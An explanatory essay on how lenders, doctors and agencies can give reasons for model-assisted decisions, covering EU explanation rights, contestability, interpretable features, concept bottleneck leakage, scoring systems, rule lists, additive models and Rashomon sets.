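The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The effect on Article 86 is less clear. That article is in a different chapter of the Act but relies on the same classification of systems as high-risk.

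### Does the law require a justification too?

These European rules all use words such as "logic" and "explanation", but none states how much a lender has to say. Górski lists possibilities ranging from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. He argues that even the formulas would fall short, because borrowers need something they can act on. In earlier research he cites, lawyers saw passages of text in which explanation methods had marked the most influential words. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure how to interpret them.

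He therefore reads the right to an explanation as including the legal justification that he thinks a refused borrower needs. The wording of the directive gives this reading some support, because a lender must explain the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic, so describing the logic alone isn't enough. Under European data-protection guidelines, organisations should also say why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. According to Górski, the Berlin data-protection authority was the first to require a justification for a decision involving automated processing.

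Article 18(3) of the directive helps his case. It requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. A European lender that scored the age of an applicant's car would therefore need to be able to defend its relevance, whereas Regulation B only requires lenders to disclose the factor. But Article 18(3) covers how the lender assesses people, so it doesn't necessarily require the lender to include the whole defence in its letter to the borrower.

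Several courts have read the GDPR more narrowly. Górski describes rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court that required a company to disclose only the overall weights of its factors, not how they worked in the individual case. Other courts have held that people don't need enough detail to recalculate their own scores. These courts wanted to protect trade secrets, and typically allowed companies to disclose the kinds of data they used and the main factors while keeping the source code and exact settings private. The GDPR's text also gives the narrow view some support, since it mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in its introductory recitals.

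In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, an American criminal case, the courts accepted that a tool for predicting reoffending was a trade secret and could remain unexplained because there was a separate rationale for the decision. Even when a judge has good reasons of her own, leaving the tool unexplained is safe only if the score had little influence on her, and that is hard to verify from reasons she wrote after seeing the score.

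The Court of Justice's 2025 judgment makes the narrowest reading hard to defend, because overall weights don't tell a customer how the company used her data to reach her result. But the judgment doesn't go as far as Górski does. A company that explains how a person's data led to her score has met a demand for an explanation, even if it hasn't shown that its choice of data was sensible. The directive's phrase "significance and effects" also seems to concern how the score affected the decision more than whether the decision was right. Górski notes that some scholars have called readings like his "creative".

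His proposal is more convincing as advice to lenders. A borrower who can express her view and ask for a review will want to know why the lender considers late payments relevant, and an officer who can't tell her will struggle to conduct the review. Any justification should still start from the factors that actually lowered the score, as Regulation B's accuracy rule requires of American refusal letters.

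### What a person needs in order to prove a decision wrong

An applicant who understands why a lender refused her may still be unable to show that the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what she would need to know to do so. They judge the decision by the lender's own standards and do not consider whether those standards are fair.

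Suppose that a lender wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%. In symbols, the right decision given her features is to approve her if

*p(x) > τ*

where *x* stands for her true features, *p(x)* for the true probability that someone with those features will repay, and *τ* for the lender's threshold, here 0.9. The lender doesn't know *p(x)*, so it uses its model's estimate. It may also have the wrong information about her, and so the wrong *x*.

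A refusal can be wrong in two senses. It is *normatively* contestable if the applicant would have repaid the loan. It is *epistemically* contestable if her true features justified approval but the lender's estimate or its data led to a refusal. A refusal can be wrong in the first sense but not the second. For example, if an applicant's features show an 85% chance of repaying and the lender's threshold is higher, the lender applies its threshold correctly by refusing her, even if she would have repaid. Nobody can observe at the time of the decision whether she would have repaid, so the first kind of error is usually very hard to prove.

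Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for three common explanation methods, a conflict between an explanation and common sense shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case, even when common sense is right. Many researchers have hoped that such conflicts would reveal mistakes and so allow people to challenge decisions.

The simplest example uses a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. Suppose the explanation shows that a lender who rejected one applicant would have approved another who was almost identical. If both applicants deserve the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval rather than the rejection.

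The second method, LIME, builds a simpler imitation of the model. This imitation might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. That would be strange, and if the imitation is close enough, some of the model's probabilities near her case must be wrong. Her own probability may still be accurate, or its error may be too small for a correction to bring her across the threshold.

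The third method, Anchors, looks for rules that hold for almost all similar cases, such as "two late payments lead to refusal". The applicant may believe that her high salary is enough for approval. If she is right, and enough similar people have both a high salary and two late payments, the model must be refusing some people it should accept. She may not be one of them, because the rule about late payments has exceptions.

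Common sense can also be wrong. A lender may treat applicants of 17 and 18 very differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. A very high income may come with irregular self-employment, so more income doesn't always mean a better chance of repayment.

Freiesleben and colleagues then identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reconsider. The simplest is a wrong feature value, if correcting it reverses the refusal. Our applicant's mistakenly recorded late payment could be one. The proof depends on the model being right about the corrected data, but a lender can hardly dispute this without casting doubt on its own model. To use this argument, the applicant has to know which values the lender held about her and what the model would have returned for the correct ones. From a letter that names only "late payments", she can work out where to look, but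 not that the lender counted two. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend that lenders show people their data and let them test a limited number of alternative inputs.

The second kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. A developer makes some choices arbitrarily, such as the random numbers that start the training, and different choices can produce models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about one person. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. At least 30% of the models are wrong about her, because 70 are wrong if approval is correct and 30 are wrong if refusal is correct.

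This is good evidence that the decision depended partly on chance, but it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. The lender could reply that most of its models agree with the refusal. The result also depends on her data being correct and on the lender having no good reason to prefer the model it chose. In a case like this, disagreement among the models seems a better reason for a careful human review than for automatic approval.

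The third kind is relevant evidence that wasn't part of the model's input. A student whose essay is flagged by a cheating detector can produce handwritten notes and dated drafts. The detector may have classified the finished text as well as anyone could, but the drafts change what it is reasonable to believe about whether she cheated. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a decision-maker uses the available information perfectly, additional information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. Real decision-makers don't use information perfectly, and the lender usually has no model that includes the new evidence. The applicant has to argue that the evidence makes enough of a difference, and an officer has to judge whether she is right.

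They argue that the GDPR already gives people some claim to all this. The right to express a point of view would cover new evidence, and the right to an explanation could include testing alternative inputs and learning how far the models disagree. This is a generous interpretation, and no court ruling they cite goes that far. It would also be expensive, since the lender would have to train several models, disclose more about how they work and respond to whatever applicants send in. They reply that it is questionable whether an organisation should automate decisions at all if it can't support people who want to contest them.

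## Features that a decision-maker can recognise

Refusal letters, feature attributions and counterfactual explanations all name features, so the reasons they give can only be as clear as those features. For example, a loan applicant can check two late payments against her own records, but she couldn't check "component 2: 1.4", and the loan officer couldn't tell her what it meant, even if she had been refused because of it.

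Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models are "only as interpretable as their features". They base this on projects in five fields, including child welfare, heart surgery and cybersecurity. In their experience, unclear features can make even a simple regression model impossible to understand.

### What training does to a feature

Engineers rarely give a model the facts as an officer would write them down, because many models can't handle words or blanks, and some learn better from numbers on a similar scale or from fewer columns. The table shows how common transformations could change a hypothetical applicant's data, and what the lender could display instead.

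| Transformation | What the model receives | What the officer could see | What the display loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | Debt ratio: 1.5 | Debt ratio: 45% | How unusual the value is |
| One-hot encoding | Permanent: 0, temporary: 0, self-employed: 1 | Employment: self-employed | The effect of each column |
| Filling in blanks | Monthly income: $2,900 | Income missing, model assumed $2,900 | Nothing |
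| Principal components | Component 2: 1.4 | Debt ratio and number of loans | The combination the model used |
| Learned embedding | 300 numbers for a letter | The letter, with influential passages marked | What about those passages mattered |

Standardising is the easiest transformation to reverse. The engineer subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. If the average ratio is 33% and the standard deviation is 8 points, an applicant with a ratio of 45% gets a value of (45 − 33) / 8 = 1.5. Multiplying 1.5 by 8 and adding 33 gives 45% again.

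One-hot encoding turns each category into a yes-or-no column. A feature attribution then gives every column its own contribution, including the columns for categories that don't apply to the applicant. If being self-employed took away 5 points, not being a permanent employee took away 3 and not being a temporary employee added 1, the lender can sum these and show a single line for employment with −7 points.

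A display should label any values that have been filled in. Satellite engineers who worked with Zytek and colleagues were confused when a display mixed real readings with estimated ones. The lender's database had a similar flaw because it stored 0 months for people who had never paid late.

Principal components are weighted sums that replace a larger number of overlapping features. Suppose component 2 is 0.7 times the standardised debt ratio plus 0.7 times the standardised number of loans, and a linear model subtracts 10 points per unit of this component. An applicant with standardised values of 1.5 and 0.5 scores 1.4 on the component and loses 14 points. The lender can attribute exactly 10.5 of those points to her debt ratio and 3.5 to her number of loans. With a non-linear model, the shares depend on the explanation method because no single way of dividing the points is correct.

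An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network learns to use in place of a text, an image or a category. The individual numbers usually have no meaning anyone can name. An engineer can trace their combined effect on a recommendation back to a passage in a text, but this doesn't show whether the model responded to the passage's content, its tone or a spelling mistake.

Lenders and agencies can also group a feature's values. In a forestry data set, Zytek and colleagues contrast a statistical elevation band of 2,525 to 3,192 metres with ecological zones such as "foothills" and "subalpine", which are easier to reason about. But if the model used the exact elevation, the word "subalpine" hides any difference in how the model treated two places in the same zone.

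### What makes a feature usable

According to Zytek and colleagues, researchers often call a feature interpretable simply because a person chose it or gave it a readable name. Of the 106 papers they reviewed, only 30 offered even a brief definition. They propose a set of separate properties instead. Engineers mainly need features that predict the outcome and are in the format the model expects. Decision-makers may need others:

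- **Readable:** users know the words and codes. "x12" fails.
- **Human-worded:** the description is how users would naturally put it. "Self-employed: TRUE" is readable but not human-worded.
- **Understandable:** the feature is a real-world quantity that users can reason about. Age usually qualifies, whereas the logarithm of humidity may not.
- **Meaningful:** users have reason to believe that the feature is related to the outcome.
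- **Abstract concept:** the feature combines measurements into an idea the field already uses, such as a student's "participation".
- **Trackable:** users can follow the value back to the raw data.
- **Simulatable:** users could recalculate the value themselves. "Test grade over time" fails because it could be a trend or a difference from the average.

Few features need all of these properties, and some of the properties conflict. "Participation" is quick to read, but a teacher who has to defend a decision will need the videos and homework behind it. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery found an average pulse less useful than the original signal. Being able to track a feature back to its underlying data seems especially valuable to someone who must answer questions about a decision, since an applicant told about "late payments" will probably first ask which ones.

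The list comes from experience in five fields, and Zytek and colleagues call it partial. They did not test whether features with these properties lead people to give better reasons.

### Child-welfare screeners and Sibyl

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county was introducing a linear model that used 461 features to estimate how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years, and turned the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. A team had five to ten minutes for each case and spent much of that time weighing risk factors against protective factors.

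In a simulated session, three teams each reviewed seven to nine past cases with the score. The researchers identified four obstacles. Screeners didn't trust the score and tended to ignore it when it contradicted their intuition. They had no clear way to resolve such disagreements, they weren't sure what the score meant, and they worried that people would look at the number and stop thinking critically.

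The researchers built Sibyl, a set of displays to accompany the score, and tested it with 12 data and social scientists and then with 13 screeners, using synthetic data. The screeners found the list of each factor's contribution helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses. They found a page for trying out other values helpful in only 16.4%, and nobody reported that the page on the model's overall logic helped.

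Many of the complaints concerned the features, and the final design changed how Sibyl displayed them:

- It shows 10 factors by default, because many of the 400 or more in the first version had almost no weight.
- It merges overlapping columns. The model used both a child's age and separate yes-or-no columns for age groups, so a group could count heavily while age itself did not. Sibyl adds these contributions together.
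- It shows only true statements. "Child has siblings: False" became "Child does not have siblings".

The true-or-false version was closer to the model's logic, as Zytek and colleagues acknowledge, but screeners found it hard to interpret.

Better wording couldn't fix every feature. In one case, the risk score fell considerably because two parents' dates of birth were missing, "which I can't imagine is protective", a screener wrote. She understood the feature but didn't find it meaningful, and she couldn't reasonably give a supervisor two missing dates as her reason for closing a case.

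The study recorded what screeners said they found helpful. It didn't measure the quality of their decisions, and they weren't asked to state a reason for the score.

### Models that predict named concepts first

Sibyl could merge and reword features because the county had already recorded facts such as age and siblings. An X-ray is only a grid of pixels, and no one can give a reason in pixels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for such data: the model first predicts concepts that professionals use, and then predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. It consists of two functions,

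*ĉ = g(x)* and *ŷ = f(ĉ)*

where *x* is the input, *ĉ* the list of predicted concepts and *ŷ* the predicted outcome. Here is a simplified version of their example, which grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 3:

1. The function *g* takes the X-ray and returns 0.9 for "narrow joint space" and 0.8 for "bone spurs".
2. The function *f* calculates the grade, say as 0.2 + 1.4 × narrowing + 1.0 × spurs, which gives 2.26.
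3. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0.
4. The function *f* recalculates the grade as 1.46.

The radiologist can now say that the grade rests on a narrow joint space and not on bone spurs.

To train such a model, engineers need past cases in which experts have labelled the concepts as well as the outcome. They can train the two functions separately or jointly. Joint training minimises the outcome error plus *λ* times the concept error, so when *λ* is small, the model may predict the concepts poorly if this improves its final predictions.

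On the knee X-rays, the jointly trained model of Koh and colleagues had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly lower than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error of such models from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, the corrections came from labels already in the data, and no radiologist worked with the model.

More recent results show how much depends on the choice of concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, invented two types of robot, so they knew exactly which body parts determined the type. An ordinary network identified 88% of the robots correctly. The basic concept bottleneck model did better or worse depending on its concepts:

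| Concepts | Accuracy without corrections | Accuracy with all uncertain concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those people would list from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled automatically | 71.9% | 53.6% |

The second list lacked some foot shapes that weren't in the training sample but appeared on 40% of the test robots, so nobody could correct those concepts.

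The corrections in the table are also always right, whereas real experts make mistakes. With the concepts from the true rule, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by correcting every uncertain concept.

### When a concept score carries something else

In the third row of the table, correcting the concepts made the model much worse. Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to *leakage*, where a concept score carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

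Leakage is possible because a concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. Suppose X-rays from a specialist clinic, where most patients have severe arthritis, have a tag in one corner. The function *g* could learn to return 0.95 for bone spurs when it detects both a spur and the tag, and 0.75 for a spur alone. The function *f* could learn to raise the grade sharply between those two values. Both scores mean that spurs are present, so checking the concept's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

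A radiologist who then says "The model gave a high grade because of the bone spurs" is wrong, since part of the grade came from the tag. She can't find the error by looking at the X-ray, because the spurs are there.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage as

*I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)*

where *C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* the model's representation of it, *Y* the outcome, and *I* the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the example, the score for bone spurs reveals more about the arthritis grade than the spurs themselves do. A score can also leak information about another concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by accuracy instead. If the best possible predictor could reach 80% from the true concepts and a model reaches 86% from its own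 scores, the leakage is 6 points.

Skirzyński and colleagues used a simple test that a hospital or lender could also run. They replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, so that 0.95 and 0.75 would both become 1. With automatically labelled concepts, this reduced accuracy about as much as real corrections did, even though no answer had changed, because the models had been relying on differences between scores that gave the same answer.

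One remedy is to let *f* see only yes-or-no answers, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. This can greatly reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. In a bird-recognition task with only 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga found that a model designed to avoid leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while one with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time. He argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so some leakage is necessary. He considers it harmless if the extra information stays separate from the part of the model that a person corrects. He prefers a partial explanation from an accurate model to one from a model that is often wrong.

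This is a good argument for using the more accurate model, but a weaker one for letting a professional cite its concepts as the whole reason for a decision. The difference of almost 26 points suggests that the unnamed values mattered a great deal. A person who uses such a model should at least be able to see how much those values affected the result.

Keeping the extra information separate doesn't make corrections safe either. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions and still get much worse when someone corrects a concept. They also tested bird-recognition models that each used 50 concepts and had an accuracy of about 78%. In a version trained to perform well once a person had corrected every concept, 91.2% of the sampled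 sequences of corrections passed through a point where the average error was higher than with no corrections. A new training method reduced this to 51.4%. The increases were mostly small, but they occur when only some concepts have been corrected, and a busy radiologist will correct one or two and stop.

### A recognisable feature can still be a bad reason

Zytek and colleagues leave out of their list whether a feature is a cause of the outcome or something a person can act on. These are separate questions, and so is whether the feature is a legitimate ground for the decision. A lender might answer them like this:

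| Feature | Recognisable | Causes missed payments | Applicant can change it | Legitimate ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | Yes | Plausibly | Yes, over time | Yes |
| Past late payments | Yes | More a sign than a cause | No, unless the record is wrong | Yes |
| Age of car | Yes | Unlikely | Yes | Doubtful |
| Neighbourhood | Yes | Doubtful | Only by moving | No |

An applicant could raise her score by buying a newer car, and might have to take on more debt to do so. The car's age is a recognisable feature that she can change, but changing it would probably make her less likely to repay the loan.

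Concept models have the same problem with causes. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that uses swelling to predict arthritis. Correcting the swelling score can improve the prediction even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis, so a doctor can justifiably say that swelling raised the predicted grade, but not that reducing the swelling would cure the knee. The Colorado screeners expected people to make this mistake with the Sibyl page that lets users try out other values, and Zytek and colleagues report that such explanations did make participants more likely to infer cause and effect.

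Grouping can also make an illegitimate feature look acceptable. Zytek and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a higher risk of reoffending for Black defendants. A developer could include race in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". A judge would recognise the phrase and might repeat it in good faith. Someone therefore has to decide whether each original feature is a legitimate ground for the decision before the developer merges it with others.

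## Models whose own calculation is the reason

An officer who recognises every feature still has to know how the model combined them. She can read this directly from an interpretable model, such as the loan scorecard. Other interpretable models are lists of if-then rules or sums of curves, and each form gives her a different kind of reason to state.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system adds and subtracts a few small whole numbers and converts the total into a risk. For a long time, experts mostly wrote these systems by hand. For example, a panel of experts chose the five factors and their point values in CHADS₂, which estimates a patient's risk of stroke.

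A computer can now choose the factors and points from data. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present a method called RiskSLIM, which looks for the points that minimise

*average loss + C × (number of features used)*

where every feature's points must be a small whole number, for example between −5 and 5. The loss for one past case is log(1 + e^(−*ys*)). Here *s* is the case's total, including a constant, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The loss is large when the event happened to someone with a very low total. *C* is the price of a feature: the score includes another one only if it lowers the average loss by at least that much.

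Training an ordinary model and rounding its weights would be easier, but rounding can badly distort the model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so three features disappear and the other three count equally. The FasterRisk method instead finds several good models with a limited number of features, multiplies each one's weights by various constants, and rounds the weights one at a time while keeping the loss low. It takes minutes on a laptop and returns a collection of scores.

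RiskSLIM is slower, but it can prove that no better score exists under the designer's requirements. A designer might allow at most three age thresholds, or require any score that counts being male to include high blood pressure or a high body-mass index as well. If the best possible score is still poor, she knows her requirements are too strict.

Researchers used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of having a seizure from the patient's history and an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

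| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Repeating pattern on one side, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of that pattern | 1 |
| Previous or suspected seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts that may themselves be small seizures | 2 |

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)) reproduces the published risks. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, compared these with what happened to 2,111 patients at six hospitals:

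| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Patients who had a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The predictions are close, though slightly too low at every score above 0. Struck and colleagues also found that the first hour of recording was enough to calculate a useful score. They recommend stopping after that hour if the score is 0, monitoring for 12 hours if it is 1, and for at least 24 hours if it is 2 or more.

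A doctor can turn this into a reason without another tool. She might say, "We're monitoring her for at least 24 hours because the first hour showed discharges repeating on one side of her brain, more than twice a second. About a quarter of patients who score this high go on to have a seizure." Both findings are in the table, and a colleague can check them against the recording and disagree. If the doctor also mentions that the patient is in a coma, she is adding a reason of her own, because coma is not in the table. It had no significant association with seizures in the validation study.

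### The rule that applied

With a rule list, the decision-maker cites a rule instead of a sum. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
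2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

*share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules*

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point.

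For a 22-year-old with two prior offences, the reason is the second rule. But the order of the rules can mislead. A 19-year-old man with five prior offences meets the first rule, so the list never reaches his record, and the reason is that he is a young man. A woman of the same age and record would get the same prediction from the third rule, so his sex made no difference to the result, even though the rule that applied to him mentions it. Before repeating the first rule as a reason, a judge should check whether a later rule would have led to the same prediction.

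CORELS learns its rules from past cases. A system can also take its rules from the law itself, as in Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-support system applied to Law*. Their system helps police and similar agencies check whether they may process personal data. One of its sources is Article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers sensitive data such as health records. In simplified form, the system encodes the article as

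*necessary* AND *safeguards* AND (*authorised by law* OR *protects vital interests* OR *already public*) → *permitted*

A separate rule prohibits the processing of sensitive data by default, and a third rule gives the permission priority over the prohibition. Suppose a police analyst wants to send a missing person's medical record to a search team:

1. She describes the situation in a form.
2. The system finds that Article 10 applies, because the record contains health data.
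3. She has entered that sharing the record is strictly necessary, that safeguards are in place, and that it would protect the person's vital interests. These facts satisfy the rule.
4. The system sets aside the default prohibition and returns "permitted", with Article 10 as the source.

If the facts don't satisfy any of the applicable rules, the system identifies the missing conditions and asks her about them. If they satisfy rules that contradict each other, it reports the conflict so that an expert can correct the rules.

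This comes much closer to a justification than the Florida list does. Górski argued that a refused borrower needs the facts, the legal provisions and an argument connecting them, and the analyst has all three. The third Florida rule reflects the fact that people with more than three prior offences were often arrested again, while Article 10 sets out what the police may do. But the analyst herself answers the hardest question in Article 10, whether the processing is strictly necessary, when she fills in the form. The system shows what follows from her answer, but she still has to defend the answer itself. Someone also has to translate each article into rules correctly, which Bouche-Pillon and colleagues currently do by hand.

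### Adding up curves

A *generalised additive model* gives each feature a curve instead of a fixed number of points. For a risk *p*, it has the form

*log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)*

The left side is the log-odds, which rises with the risk. On the right, *b* is a constant, each *x* is a feature, and each *f* is a curve the model learns from data. The loan scorecard is also a sum of this kind, but its curves are straight lines.

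To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and looks at the height of the curve there. That height is what the feature adds to the log-odds. A curve for age could stay flat until 65 and then climb steeply, whereas a linear model has to use the same slope for every age. Here is an invented example for a patient with pneumonia:

| Term | Patient | Added to the log-odds |
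|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.2 |
| Age | 82 | +0.9 |
| Blood oxygen | Low | +0.7 |
| Asthma | Yes | −0.4 |
| **Total** | | **−1.0** |

A total of −1.0 corresponds to a 27% risk of death. Without the asthma term, the total would be −0.6 and the risk 35%.

The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 was additive, so its mistake was easy to see. Asthma had its own term, which was negative and so lowered the predicted risk. Researchers had found the same pattern in the 1990s, when a rule-learning program concluded that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. Their most accurate model was a neural network trained on the same data. They worried that it had learned this too, along with other mistakes that nobody could see, and decided not to use it on patients.

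With an additive model, doctors can set the asthma term to zero, so that patients no longer get a lower score for having asthma. This is safer than deleting asthma from the data and retraining, because the model could then attribute some of asthma's effect to related features such as wheezing. But after either change, a doctor still can't learn from the model how dangerous pneumonia is for an asthmatic she sends home, because the data contain few asthmatics who went without aggressive treatment. The curve also didn't show why asthma appeared protective, so people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics had to explain it.

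A simple sum can't represent a feature that matters only in combination with another, such as a drug that is dangerous only for older patients. Designers can add terms for pairs of features and display each term as a grid of colours, but each added term makes it harder for a doctor to say what mattered.

### Rudin's case against opaque models

Rudin, who helped to develop RiskSLIM, FasterRisk and CORELS, argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She objects mainly to explanations that imitate the original model. No imitation can match an opaque model in every case, because the imitation could then replace the model. If an imitation is right in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

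An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, by building a linear imitation of it that included race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, "because he is black" would be a false explanation of a COMPAS score, even if the imitation predicted the score accurately.

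Two of Rudin's other arguments concern the judge. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current offence is, so the judge has to weigh that separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see the omission immediately in a readable score. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries about each person. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, independently of each other, about 73% of forms have at least one. A judge can check three rules against a file much more easily.

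The argument about imitations is strong, but it doesn't cover every post-hoc explanation. A lender can rerun an opaque model with one fewer late payment and find out for certain whether the applicant would have passed. Rudin replies that the smallest sufficient change may differ from person to person, and that a statement about what would have changed the result still leaves out whatever the database leaves out. Both objections limit how useful such a statement is without making it false.

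### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Many developers choose opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are necessarily more accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. Her best-known evidence is that the three-rule Florida list had similar error rates to COMPAS on data from the same county. This is a fairly weak test, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than with a standard machine-learning algorithm. But she also cites studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

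Her experience predicting failures in New York's electrical grid with colleagues is more informative. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Understanding the results helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models they found were readable and had few features.

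More recent results are less favourable. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 data sets from fields such as credit, medicine and criminal justice. Four of the models each combined many decision trees, which makes them hard to read, and averaged between 81.8% and 82.7% accuracy. The fifth, a linear model called logistic regression, averaged 79.2%. At those rates, a lender with 10,000 applicants would make about 350 more wrong predictions with logistic regression than with the most accurate of the other four.

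That comparison probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. All five models used their default settings, and logistic regression can only fit straight lines. Liu and colleagues note that splitting each feature into yes-or-no columns, such as "over 45" and "over 60", turns a linear model into a flexible additive one, and they cite work in which such models match the best alternatives. The 2026 study didn't include an additive model with curves. It also compared accuracy only in passing, and some of its data sets, such as those on board games, have little to do with decisions about people.

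For images the cost can be much larger, as it was for Espinosa Zarlenga's bird-recognition model with only 22 concepts.

The evidence doesn't establish that readable models are generally less accurate than opaque ones, or that they never are. A lender can find out for its own applicants by training both kinds and comparing them. Rudin proposes two rules that would force such a comparison. The stricter would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. The milder would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She concedes that readable models can take more computing, expertise and time to build, which matters to a small agency without specialists.

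### Equally accurate models, different reasons

For many tasks there are a large number of models that perform about equally well. Researchers call them the *Rashomon set*, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If *L(M)* is the average loss of model *M*, and *M\** is the best model, the set contains every model for which

*L(M) ≤ L(M\*) + ε*

where *ε* is the small loss in performance that the designer will accept.

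Liu and colleagues provide a small example. FasterRisk produced two scores from the same data to estimate the risk that a breast lesion is malignant:

| Finding | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Smooth, clearly defined edge | −5 | −5 |
| Spiky edge | 2 | 2 |
| Aged 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

On new patients, the probability that a malignant lesion scored higher than a benign one was 0.853 for score A and 0.859 for score B. A 50-year-old woman with an oval lesion whose edge is neither smooth nor spiky would get −2 points and a risk of 22.8% from score A, but 1 point and a risk of 34.6% from score B. A doctor faithfully reporting score A would tell her that the oval shape is reassuring, while a doctor faithfully reporting score B would tell her that her age raises the risk.

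Liu and colleagues suggest that users choose the score that best fits their knowledge of the field. A lender could likewise look for an equally accurate model that ignores the age of an applicant's car, so that its officers would never have to defend that factor. Their reasons would be real rather than invented afterwards, because the lender would use the model it explains. But the lender has to choose the model before it sees the applicant. If it could pick a different one for each refusal, it could nearly always find a presentable reason.

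The same freedom makes any single reason seem less reliable. Freiesleben and colleagues considered equally good models that give different decisions on whether to approve someone. Thackshanaramana examined whether models that give the same decision about a person also do so for the same reasons.

He repeated the training with three random seeds and kept only the test cases on which all five models made the same yes-or-no prediction, on average 68.3% of them. For each case, he applied SHAP, a feature attribution method, to every model. He then compared each pair of models' feature rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

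| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| All 93,510 comparisons: share with a correlation below 0.5 | 35.4% |
| Two tree-based models: average correlation | 0.676 |
| A tree-based model and logistic regression: average correlation | 0.415 |
| All comparisons: at least one of the top three features differs | 76.8% |

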